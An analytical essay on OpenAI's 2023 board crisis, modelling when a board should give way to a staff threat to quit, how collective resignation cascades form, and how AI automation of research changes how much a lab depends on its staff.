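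The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because signing a letter is much easier than resigning. A threat is credible if the people making it would find it worth carrying out should the other side refuse. Some of the signers in 2023 might have stayed once Altman was gone for good. Microsoft's promise of jobs weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. The promise improved the employees' outside option, which is what they would get if they left, but each of them would still have had to resign.

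In 2023 the fourth premise was false at first, as Sutskever's surprise at the revolt shows. The board's ignorance delayed the limit's effect but did not remove it. A board that doesn't foresee a walkout announces its decision and then has to reverse it, instead of dropping the plan in private. Directors can also make the opposite mistake, taking a bluff seriously and giving in to people who would have stayed. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, or any plan the directors gave up in advance, since neither leaves much of a public record.

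Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a fifth, that the loss exceeds the gain. A board can value the company, expect to lose part of it, and still think the decision is worth the loss. The conclusion is also too absolute, because the board has to change its decision only enough to keep people, which may not mean reversing it completely. In Gehlbach's model, bargaining leaves each side with something, as the 2023 settlement did.

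### Weighing the loss against the gain

A simple inequality makes the missing comparison. Let *G* be what the decision gains for the mission, *p* the probability that people leave, *s* the share of the company's value that goes with them, and *V* what the whole company is worth to the mission. The board should hold firm if

*G* > *p* × *s* × *V*

Suppose the company is worth 100 and the board's decision would bring a gain of 40. The board thinks a walkout is 80% likely and would destroy 70% of the company's value. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56, which exceeds the gain, so the board should reverse its decision. It should hold firm only if it thinks a walkout is less than about 57% likely. The threat can succeed even if the directors think there is a good chance that it is a bluff.

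This version treats whatever leaves OpenAI as lost to the world. In 2023 most of it would have gone to Microsoft. Let *t* be the share of the departing capability that survives under a new owner, and *r* its worth to the mission there compared with its worth at OpenAI. An equally trusted owner has an *r* of 1. A less trusted owner has a lower one, and *r* is negative if the new owner would use the capability in ways that harm the mission. The condition becomes

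*G* > *p* × *s* × *V* × (1 − *t* × *r*)

The table applies this to a decision that gains 40. Each row changes only what it names, and all the numbers are invented.

| Case | Expected loss | Should the board hold firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 80% chance of a walkout, 70% of value lost, nothing survives elsewhere | 56 | No |
| Chance of a walkout falls to 40% | 28 | Yes |
| 90% of the lost capability goes to an owner the board half trusts (*r* = 0.5) | 30.8 | Yes |
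| 90% goes to an owner who would do harm with it (*r* = −0.5) | 81.2 | No |
| The board values the company at 50 | 28 | Yes |
| The board values the company at 130, because the Foundation also lives on its shares | 72.8 | No |

A rival's job offer weakens the board by making a walkout more likely. It also preserves the capability that departing staff would take with them, which helps a board that can tolerate the new owner and hurts one that fears it. OpenAI's directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic, so a mass move there would probably have troubled them much less than a move to Microsoft under Altman.

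The inequality also assumes that the board gets its 40 whether or not anyone leaves, which was doubtful in 2023. Murati believed the directors wanted above all to keep Altman from controlling AGI. If so, a walkout would have defeated their purpose, because he would have led many of the same people at Microsoft with no nonprofit board above him. Microsoft's offer hurt the board mainly by making the dismissal pointless. When the decision does good only if the staff stay, its expected gain is (1 − *p*) × *G*, here 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is too little to outweigh even the 30.8 in the half-trusted case.

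A board that gives way shows its staff that threats work and can expect more of them, which is a reason to hold firm. If avoiding further threats is worth another 20, the gain in the starting case rises to 60 and the board should accept the expected loss of 56. The directors of 2023 had little reason to count this benefit, since most of them were negotiating their own departure, but their successors have more reason to do so.

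### How the board's aims move the ceiling

Rearranging the first inequality shows that the largest expected loss a board can accept, as a share of the company's value, is *G*/*V*. If a decision gains 40, a board that values the company at 100 can accept an expected loss of up to 40% of that value. A board that values it at 50, because it would be content with a smaller and slower OpenAI, can accept up to 80%. A board that values it below 40 can accept any loss, because giving in would be worse than losing the whole company.

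By contrast, the Foundation's financial stake lowers the ceiling on acceptable losses. If the Foundation plans to fund charitable work by selling some of its OpenAI shares, a walkout also threatens that work. In the table, this raises the company's worth to 130 and cuts the acceptable loss to about 31%. The recapitalization may therefore have lowered the ceiling without changing the Foundation's right to choose directors. The Foundation could raise the ceiling again, without giving up any control, by selling some of its shares and investing the money elsewhere.

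A member of both boards may also face a different ceiling in each role. Shareholders' returns make the company's survival more valuable, but they count only on the company's board, and not in safety decisions.

A higher ceiling on the board's power is not always better, because staff who can stop a board from enforcing safety rules may also stop it from making a serious mistake. The inequality uses the board's own estimate of the gain, which can be wrong.

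### Ceilings, vetoes and other limits

A board may give way for reasons other than the threat that people will leave. One test is to ask what the directors would do if nobody could leave. If they would go ahead, the threat is what stops them. If not, they may, for example, have been persuaded by a good argument, or captured, meaning that they have come to share management's interests through friendship, money or dependence on what management tells them. Sutskever's change of side was mostly a response to the threat, because he withdrew his support when he thought the company would be destroyed. The test is hard to apply from outside the boardroom, because a captured board and one that fears departures may both approve everything management proposes.

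Directors' legal duties limit their power separately from threats to leave. Smith (2002), in *The Critical Resource Theory of Fiduciary Duty*, describes a fiduciary as someone who acts on another's behalf and has discretion over a critical resource that belongs to the other. Courts can enforce the loyalty that fiduciaries owe. Smith distinguishes this from self-help, in which owners protect themselves by threatening to withdraw their property. Employees do the same with their labour when they threaten to resign. Such threats limit directors even when their decisions break no duty, and directors remain bound by their duty even if every employee would stay. Both limits can lead to the same decision, because directors who owe loyalty to a mission may conclude that it requires them to reverse a decision that is about to wreck the organization.

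Employees' threat to leave differs from a veto, though commentators sometimes describe powerful employees as having one. A veto is a right to block a decision. The Foundation, for example, has the right to refuse a change in the company's mission, and can use it whenever the question comes up, without anyone else's agreement and without loss to itself. Employees must persuade each other, risk their own pay and start again with every dispute, and the board can still defy them if it will bear the loss. But employees can also do more than block decisions. OpenAI's staff asked for new directors, suggested Bret Taylor by name and got him.

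### Different decisions provoke different people

The limit on the board's power varies from decision to decision. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, authority over a decision depends on how much each side cares about it. They also consider a principal who lets the agent act freely but must take a loss to step in afterwards. If stepping in means losing 20, a board will put up with a mistake that loses it 5 and correct one that loses it 50. Management then has real authority over small matters even if nobody threatens to leave.

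Dismissing a chief executive simultaneously provokes nearly all his employees and the investors who backed him. Delaying a model mainly affects the teams that built it and the shareholders who expected revenue from it. Employees who worry about safety may welcome the delay, and some might leave if the board allowed the release, so the threats to leave partly offset each other. Turning down a customer's contract disappoints the customer and the sales staff, but most researchers may hardly notice. Turning down a contract for computing power is more dangerous because the supplier may have other buyers for its chips.

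In the model, a delay might carry a 10% chance of departures that would cost 20% of the company's value. The expected loss is 2% of that value, which a modest gain in safety would outweigh. The board could therefore use its power over releases much more freely than its power over the chief executive. But these losses add up over repeated delays. People who resent the delays can leave one at a time without signing a letter, and the board may not connect their departures with its decisions.

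A chief executive can also threaten to resign over a blocked release. The staff then have to decide whether they want to keep their leader, the issue that united them in 2023, and delaying a model may become as damaging for the board as dismissing him.

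## When a collective threat to quit is credible

By the end of Monday 20 November 2023, 747 OpenAI employees had signed a letter to the directors threatening to quit, but only a handful had resigned. The directors had to judge how many of the signers would leave. The number of signatures was a poor guide, because signing took a minute and did not end anyone's employment.

### What the signers committed themselves to

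The employees' letter, reprinted in full in *OpenAI Coup* (D'Cruze, 2023), is loosely worded. The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and they gave no date for leaving "imminently". Signing did not contractually oblige anyone to quit or to accept a job at Microsoft.

Signing made it awkward for employees to stay under the same directors, because they had told them they were "unable to work for or with" people who lacked competence and judgement. But this mattered mainly to those who signed early, because a board that can make life hard for ten signers can hardly punish 97% of its staff.

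### Why each person waits for the others

An employee considering resigning has to guess what her colleagues will do. If she resigns and few others do, she has given up a good job and OpenAI carries on. But if nearly all of them leave and she stays, she will be at a company with too few people to build its next model.

Suppose an employee values her job at 10 if everyone stays and at 2 if everyone else leaves. Leaving is worth 5 to her if she goes alone and 7 if all her colleagues go too. If both values change linearly with the fraction *f* of the staff who leave, staying is worth 10 − 8*f* and leaving is worth 5 + 2*f*. The two are equal when *f* is 0.5, so she will leave only if she expects more than 385 of the 770 employees to leave. If another company promises to match her pay, and this adds 2 to the value of leaving, the threshold falls to 0.3, or 231 people.

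Even with matched pay, she would rather everyone stayed, which is worth 10 to her, than that everyone left, which is worth 9. But she will still go if she thinks the others are going. Her best choice is to do what most people do, so everyone staying and everyone leaving can both be stable outcomes. One commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, where outsiders guessed at the staff's motives, called this a prisoner's dilemma. That isn't quite right, because in a prisoner's dilemma leaving would be her best choice whatever the others did.

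*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, explains how collective action spreads through a group. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people stand in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins in, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

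The table applies this to a staff of 770, with invented numbers. Each group has one threshold for signing and a higher one for resigning, and a joint job offer lowers the threshold for resigning.

| Group | People | Signs once this many have signed | Resigns once this many have resigned, no joint offer | Resigns once this many have resigned, joint offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First movers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
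| Their close colleagues | 60 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Committed staff | 120 | 50 | 150 | 80 |
| Undecided staff | 250 | 150 | 350 | 200 |
| Reluctant staff | 290 | 400 | 600 | 500 |
| Holdouts | 30 | Never | Never | Never |
| **Final total** | **770** | **740 sign** | **20 resign** | **450 resign** |

Every group except the holdouts signs, for a total of 740 signatures. Without a joint offer, only 20 people resign, because the next group is waiting for 50 resignations. With the offer, the 20 first movers lead 60 more to resign, those 80 lead another 120, and those 200 lead another 250. Resignations stop at 450 because the reluctant staff are waiting for 500. A board that saw only the signatures could not tell whether 20 people or 450 would leave.

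The outcome can also depend on one person. If one of the first movers stays, 739 people still sign, but only 19 resign, even with the joint offer.

Nobody has published the thresholds of OpenAI's real employees. The number of signatures kept rising through Monday, which fits a cascade of this kind, but it could also have risen because people were waking up and reading their messages.

### Public unanimity and private doubt

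As more people signed, not signing became more conspicuous. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of social pressure. When many people do this, public opinion looks more united than private opinion is, and it can change suddenly because people who hide their doubts don't know how many others share them.

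A commenter in *Why did OpenAI employees sign* saw this danger at OpenAI. If Altman came back, the few missing names would amount to a public list of people who did not like the boss. The commenter compared this to Communist elections in which the party won 99% of the vote. Another commenter said the request to sign might come from one's own manager. These were guesses by people outside the company, but the order of the names gives them some support. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and other senior staff are listed right after Murati.

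*Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* (Sohail) summarizes a December 2023 Business Insider report in which some employees said they felt pressure to sign the letter. One told reporters that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars in equity were at stake. That employee had a financial reason to want Altman back, which was not the reason given in the letter. How many others felt the same is unknown. A secret ballot might have shown how many did, but the executives who would normally organize a staff survey had signed the letter themselves.

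### Microsoft's offer

OpenAI's employees had many chances to take jobs elsewhere individually that weekend. Fortune (2023) described Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, as one of those trying to poach them. Offers like his help individuals but split up the group. Nadella wanted to prevent this, and testified that he did not want recruiters to hire the employees away one by one, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

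Microsoft had prepared a destination for departing OpenAI employees about 32 hours after the board dismissed Altman. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning that he had an idea, according to the court documents that GeekWire examined. At 8:25 that evening he forwarded a message from Microsoft's Brad Smith, which said that the lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. The texts show that the subsidiary had not yet been legally established on Saturday evening, although Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that it already had been that morning.

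The plan removed most of the reasons to wait. Each employee knew where the others would go, who would be in charge, and that there was a job for everyone. The work could have continued much as before because Microsoft already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, as Siegler points out in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*.

Toner, a director at the time, testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threats and that its offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Her testimony is the most direct evidence that the offer influenced the board, because she had been willing to see the company fail.

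Microsoft's Kevin Scott publicly promised to match OpenAI employees' pay only hours before the board rehired Altman, according to an account in The Information that Siegler quotes. That places the promise on Tuesday, when 747 people had already signed the letter. Some may have heard of it privately before signing. The public promise cannot explain why they signed, but it could have made resigning easier.

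Sohail notes that Microsoft's promise to the employees was verbal and not legally binding, and that one employee doubted Microsoft would really pay for the equity people left behind. Hundreds of Microsoft workers were reportedly furious about the promise, in a year when the company had laid off more than 10,000 people and frozen salaries. But Nadella had a strong motive to keep his word. He said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. Once people had started resigning, refusing to take them would have brought about that outcome.

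### What the offer would have cost

Atkins reported that Nadella offered up to $29 billion, about $4 billion more than other accounts give. GeekWire says Nadella confirmed roughly $25 billion in his deposition, and The American Bazaar gives nearly the same figure from his trial testimony.

Text messages disclosed in the lawsuit explain the gap between the two figures, which come from one estimate. Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer and the second person to sign the staff letter, wrote to Altman and Nadella that paying OpenAI's employees for their equity would take $25 billion without Sutskever, or $29 billion with his vested units. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) names the same three executives as the participants. The estimate therefore came from Lightcap, although some reports attribute it to Microsoft or one of OpenAI's co-founders.

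$25 billion is about $32 million for each of 770 people, though the real amounts must have varied enormously. It is also nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Employees were then preparing to sell units at a valuation of $86 billion, which would make $25 billion 29% of the company. Siegler instead uses a valuation of $29 billion from earlier share sales and concludes that Microsoft would in effect have paid for the whole company, a much less believable share for the staff.

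### Would the signers have gone?

The people who resigned on the Friday night are the best evidence that the threat was real, because they quit before Microsoft had offered anything. They included Brockman, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* describes the latter two as key leaders on GPT-4 and GPT-5. In Granovetter's terms, their threshold was zero. But there were only a few of them, and they were among the people in the field who could most easily find another job.

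Scott's emails from that weekend, quoted by GeekWire, suggest that many more employees were willing to quit. He wrote that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. Colleagues could not see those messages, so peer pressure explains them less well than it explains the letter. But the senders had a reason to appear loyal, since Altman might soon be their boss again.

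Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, signed the employees' threat to join Microsoft and later explained why under oath, as a witness called by Musk's lawyers. She told the jury she feared that without Altman, OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. SarkariForms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article, quotes her view that his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Because she signed to keep employees from ending up at Microsoft, her signature shows that she wanted the board to bring Altman back, but it is almost no evidence that she would have resigned if the board had refused.

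DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) cites anonymous sources who spoke to Business Insider. A former employee who was still in touch with the staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Others considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, and were relieved not to have to go there. DailyAI and Sohail rely on the same Business Insider report, so their accounts count as one piece of evidence.

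Insiders also said in that report that the staff were ready to act on their threat but intended to look for jobs at other AI startups. If so, they were bluffing more about where they would go than about whether they would leave. The board would have lost them either way, but a complete walkout is less likely when employees prefer different startups. They again have to guess what their colleagues will do, and the reluctant ones have good reason to wait.

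If the board had refused, several hundred people, including many of the senior researchers, would probably have left within weeks for Microsoft and other companies. It seems unlikely that all 747 would have gone to Microsoft.

### A bluff the board could not test

If many signers would have stayed, the directors may have given in too easily. They could have refused, kept the reluctant majority and rebuilt. Kuran's argument partly supports this view, since a revolt that rests partly on concealed doubts can collapse as quickly as it formed. This one might have collapsed if a few well-known researchers had publicly withdrawn their names.

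But the directors did not know how many doubters there were, and they could have reason to give way without expecting a complete walkout. Take the board from the earlier example, which values the company at 100 and its decision at 40. Suppose it considers three outcomes equally likely: almost nobody leaves, half the company's value goes, or 90% of it goes. The expected loss is (0 + 50 + 90) ÷ 3, or about 47. That exceeds 40, so the board should back down, even though it sees only a one-in-three chance of the mass exodus threatened in the letter.

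The directors could test the threat only by waiting, which they did from Monday morning until late on Tuesday. There was no mass departure in that time, but they could learn little from this, because negotiations were still going on and employees had every reason to wait for the outcome. The directors would have learned more by waiting longer, but recruiters might have hired the best people in the meantime.

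The directors could have found out for certain whether employees would leave only by refusing their demands outright. They could perhaps have reversed themselves after a first wave of departures, since Brockman and the researchers who resigned on the Friday all came back. But people who had settled into better-paid jobs elsewhere would have been harder to recover, and Altman could have asked for more. Even if the threat was a bluff, it was enough in 2023 because the directors could have lost the company by testing it.

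### Could the same threat form today?

OpenAI now has about 4,500 employees, nearly six times as many as it had then. If people's thresholds depend on the share of colleagues who have left, the example would need 117 first movers instead of 20. They would also have to influence sales and product staff they have never met, who may not care much who runs the research. A large and varied staff is more likely to have a gap in its thresholds where the departures stop.

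Hiring everyone would also be far more expensive. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, each 10% of the company that employees own is worth about $85 billion, more than three times Lightcap's estimate for the entire staff. A new employer might not need to replace shares people already own, but it is hard to think of one that could promise jobs and matching equity to 4,500 people over a weekend.

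If no single company offered to hire everyone, as Microsoft did in 2023, employees could still repeat that year's threat if several employers announced almost at once that they would each take whole teams. Someone would have to arrange this in secret or within a few days of the board's decision, and the teams would have to keep to one set of demands while negotiating with different companies. Alternatively, a dismissed chief executive could start a new company, if investors and compute suppliers committed quickly enough for ordinary employees to believe in it. In either case, nearly everyone would have to share the grievance at the same moment, as they did when the board dismissed Altman.

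Competition for individual researchers makes such unity harder. Hemmadi mentions that Meta hired a co-founder away from Safe Superintelligence, the startup Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, and has reportedly offered some researchers packages worth a billion dollars. A researcher with an offer like that can leave alone, but the offer doesn't help colleagues who haven't received one.

A small group of employees can also make a credible threat. If a board's main worry is losing the people who train its largest models, and there are, say, 300 of them, a rival would need to hire less than 7% of the workforce. Those 300 know one another and can find out in an afternoon who would go. Their threat would be narrower than the one in the 2023 letter and much easier to carry out.

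## How much of a lab's capability leaves with its staff

A walkout hurts a lab only to the extent that departing staff take something the lab cannot quickly replace. The loss affects the products a lab already sells differently from the model it hopes to build next.

### What stays and what goes

| Part of the lab's capability | After a walkout | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Stay | Today's products |
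| Code and research records | Stay, though few people left may understand them | Both |
| Training data | Stays | The next model |
| Compute contracts | Stay, and so do the bills | Both |
| Customers and brand | Stay at first | Today's products |
| Tacit knowledge | Goes | The next model |
| Research judgment | Goes | The next model |
| Working teams | Go if the members leave together, otherwise break up | The next model |

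Tacit knowledge is unwritten know-how, such as how to recognize early that a training run is going wrong, or why a promising idea failed two years ago. Research judgment is the ability to choose which experiments to run with scarce computing time. Employees in California can legally take both to a competitor, but not their employer's files. That restriction would have mattered less if staff had moved to Microsoft in 2023, because Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology.

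Running a finished model takes far fewer people than building one. A group not much larger than the 23 employees who had not signed the 2023 letter might have kept ChatGPT working for weeks with help from Microsoft, whose data centres ran it, but could not have trained its successor.

But a product loses value quickly once it stops improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a lab that stood still for a year would face rivals whose models could handle tasks about eight times as long as its own could. Customers who stayed after the walkout would then have good reason to leave.

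### What research groups lose with a colleague

Economists have measured the value of colleagues by studying sudden deaths because, unlike resignations, they don't depend on how well the group was doing. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) tracked researchers who had co-written papers with 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and stayed lower. That drop doesn't include the loss of the star's own work.

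*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used US tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study how an inventor's death affected co-inventors. An earlier draft covers 4,714 inventors who died and compares changes in their co-inventors' careers with changes in those of similar inventors over the same years. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors earned 4% less, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. The fall came from close-knit teams, whose members become more valuable to each other the longer they work together, rather than from disruption at the firm.

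Both studies probably understate how much a walkout would affect the people who stay, because a death removes only one colleague. They may overstate the effect of a single resignation at a large lab, where many people do similar work.

A star's absence can also make room for others. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. The dead scientists' collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards, but the number of articles by other scientists rose by 8.6%, and these were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these other scientists had not worked in the field before. A lab might see something similar if junior researchers have been waiting for a chance to try their own ideas. But a company with competitors can't wait for newcomers as easily as science as a whole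 can.

Groysberg and Nanda's *Can They Take It With Them?* examined analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately and for at least five years after. The published version adds that those who moved to an equally capable firm did worse for only two years. Those who moved to a better firm, or brought teammates, showed no significant decline. Some of the difference may come from who gets such offers, since banks presumably hire whole teams only when they expect them to do well.

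Bankruptcy is the closest parallel to a mass departure because it forces everyone out at once. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye found that US inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer failed. But former collaborators often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive.

AI researchers depend on their employer for computing power more than analysts do, because they need enormous amounts of it. A team that moves to a well-equipped company, as OpenAI's staff could have done in 2023, should therefore lose little of its capability, while one that starts from nothing may lose a lot.

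### The groups that have left OpenAI

OpenAI has lost senior people repeatedly since 2020. The table counts only those who went from OpenAI to each destination.

| Destination | Who left | First model of its own | OpenAI releases that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least seven people, 2020 to 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | Codex, August 2021; ChatGPT, November 2022; GPT-4, March 2023 |
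| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever and at least one colleague, 2024 | None by mid-2025 | o1, September 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | About 20 people, 2024 to early 2025 | None by January 2026 | o3, April 2025; GPT-5, August 2025 |
| Meta | Ten or more researchers, summer 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 |

The Anthropic group did OpenAI the most lasting harm. It included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper. They left partly because of concern about safety. They took about two years to release a model to the public and about three to match OpenAI's best, with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. By late 2026 Anthropic was building some of the strongest models in the world.

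OpenAI may have slowed down after the group left. About 16 months separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, and 33 months separated GPT-3 from GPT-4. But GPT-4 was a far bigger undertaking, and OpenAI released several other important products while working on it. Nobody can say how much sooner GPT-4 would have come if the group had stayed.

Safe Superintelligence is poor evidence of how much capability leaves with staff, because Sutskever planned no products there before a safe superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati started after leaving OpenAI in September 2024, is better evidence. About two-thirds of its first 30 or so employees came from OpenAI, but its first product, released a year after Murati left, was a service for adapting other companies' open models. In January 2026, three of its senior researchers, including the co-founder Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI.

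Meta's recruits had the chips and money of one of the world's largest companies from their first day. Their group took about nine months to release a model that was nearly as good as the leading ones. That was much faster than Anthropic, as expected from the research on star analysts, although Meta also had existing AI staff and the methods were better known by 2025. At least two recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks.

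The damage from a departure should appear a year or more later, so OpenAI's steady releases do not show that it can lose almost anyone. GPT-5, for example, came out shortly after Meta's hiring campaign, when the people who left had already done their part of the work. OpenAI was still one of the leading labs in late 2026, more than two years after Sutskever left, which suggests that it can replace even very senior people if they leave in small groups, but it has never had to replace a large part of its research staff at once.

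### Does automation make staff less necessary?

When the board dismissed Altman, people wrote nearly all of a lab's code. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's products and systems, and the typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

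If AI can do most of a lab's work, its board should have less to fear from staff who threaten to leave. The remaining staff could get more done and use AI to understand systems their former colleagues built. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines with little explanation, and it found the faulty setting in about two hours, when this would normally have taken two or three days. Work done through AI agents also leaves a written record of what people tried and why, so some of their tacit knowledge may stay with the company when they leave.

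In a small experiment reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the independent evaluator METR gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. For work of this kind, a lab that switched to the newer model could lose about 45% of its staff's hours and still finish on time, though a rival with the same model and a full staff would finish sooner.

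The best evidence on a whole lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarized in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other labs' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

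The public cannot check much of this because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but its analysis of the possible bottlenecks was also left out, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

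The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. This would help a board facing a walkout a little, because the lab would keep its computing contracts when staff left. But Tadepalli also stresses that without researchers, the lab would have nothing worth running on that compute.

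METR measured how fast Anthropic works with its staff in place. A lab can become twice as fast and still depend just as much on the people directing the work. Judging whether it could manage without them requires evidence of what AI does on its own, and there is less of that.

Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

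### Why the remaining people may matter more

Automating most of a job can raise the value of the part that is left. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show that when machines take over some of a set of interdependent tasks, workers' pay can rise because they can concentrate on the remaining tasks, which become the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI labs, where a shortage of human labour could hold up progress if AI can help with only part of the research.

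Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 10 spent choosing what to do and 90 spent carrying it out. If half of the people who make the choices leave, choosing takes 20 days and the project takes 10% longer. Now suppose AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster, so the full team would finish in 19 days, 10 of them spent on choices. Losing half of the people who make those choices still adds 10 days, but the project now takes 53% longer.

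The people who carry out the work, by contrast, matter less once AI does most of it. Before automation, losing half of them would have made the project take nearly twice as long. Afterwards, their departure might barely slow it. Automation therefore shifts the power to hurt the lab from most of its staff to a few. This does little to help a board, because a small group can organize a departure more easily.

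Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company believes people's remaining advantage is in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to give up on an approach.

This advantage may not last. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer one did so 64% of the time. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A board would presumably most hate to lose the researchers who usually choose well.

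Experts also disagree about how soon AI could replace researchers. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. If so, researchers' leverage will peak soon and then collapse. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automated research that Toner, a former OpenAI director, helped organize. It says some observers see the current use of AI as a sign that full automation is coming, while others regard it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

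OpenAI may depend on its staff to a different degree than Anthropic does, so OpenAI's directors need information about their own lab. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs. Directors could ask management for this figure without waiting for publication. They should also ask which people direct the rest of the research.

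### An estimate of the loss

A formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough idea of what a walkout would do to the next model. Redwood, an AI safety research group, was estimating how much AI assistance speeds up a lab, but its formula also works in reverse. It makes progress in algorithms, meaning better methods for building models, depend on labour *L* and experimental compute *C*:

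progress in algorithms = *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

Redwood attributes about two-thirds of overall AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs. Suppose 30% of the research staff leave and compute stays the same. Progress in algorithms falls to 0.7<sup>0.55</sup>, or 0.82, of its former pace. Overall progress falls to (2/3 × 0.82) + 1/3 = 0.88 of its former pace, so the lab progresses 12% more slowly.

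The table repeats this calculation for three sizes of walkout under different assumptions about who leaves and what AI can do. Each figure is the fall in the lab's overall pace of progress.

| Research staff who leave | Average researchers leave | The best researchers leave first | AI does half the work without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 13% | 1% |
| 30% | 12% | 29% | 6% |
| 95% | 54% | 59% | 20% |

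When the best staff leave first, the three groups are assumed to account for 25%, 60% and 98% of the lab's effective research labour. The estimates also assume that everyone who stays becomes 10% less productive, which is between the figures found by Azoulay et al. and Jaravel et al. The last column assumes that the leavers are average and that AI works just as well without them. If AI instead multiplies what each researcher does, the lab also loses the AI's contribution to each leaver's work, and the percentages are the same as in the first column.

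The most important of the invented numbers is the one for the best researchers. In this example, losing the 5% of staff who are the best researchers would reduce the lab's capability slightly more than losing an average 30%. A board that counts signatures without checking whose they are could badly misjudge the threat.

The formula is uncertain. Redwood Research considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 plausible, which would put the loss between 7% and 15% if 30% of staff left and they were of average ability. The formula also treats labour as the speed at which everyone works, and Redwood regards a larger staff as much less useful than a faster one. The loss from average researchers leaving may therefore be smaller than the table implies.

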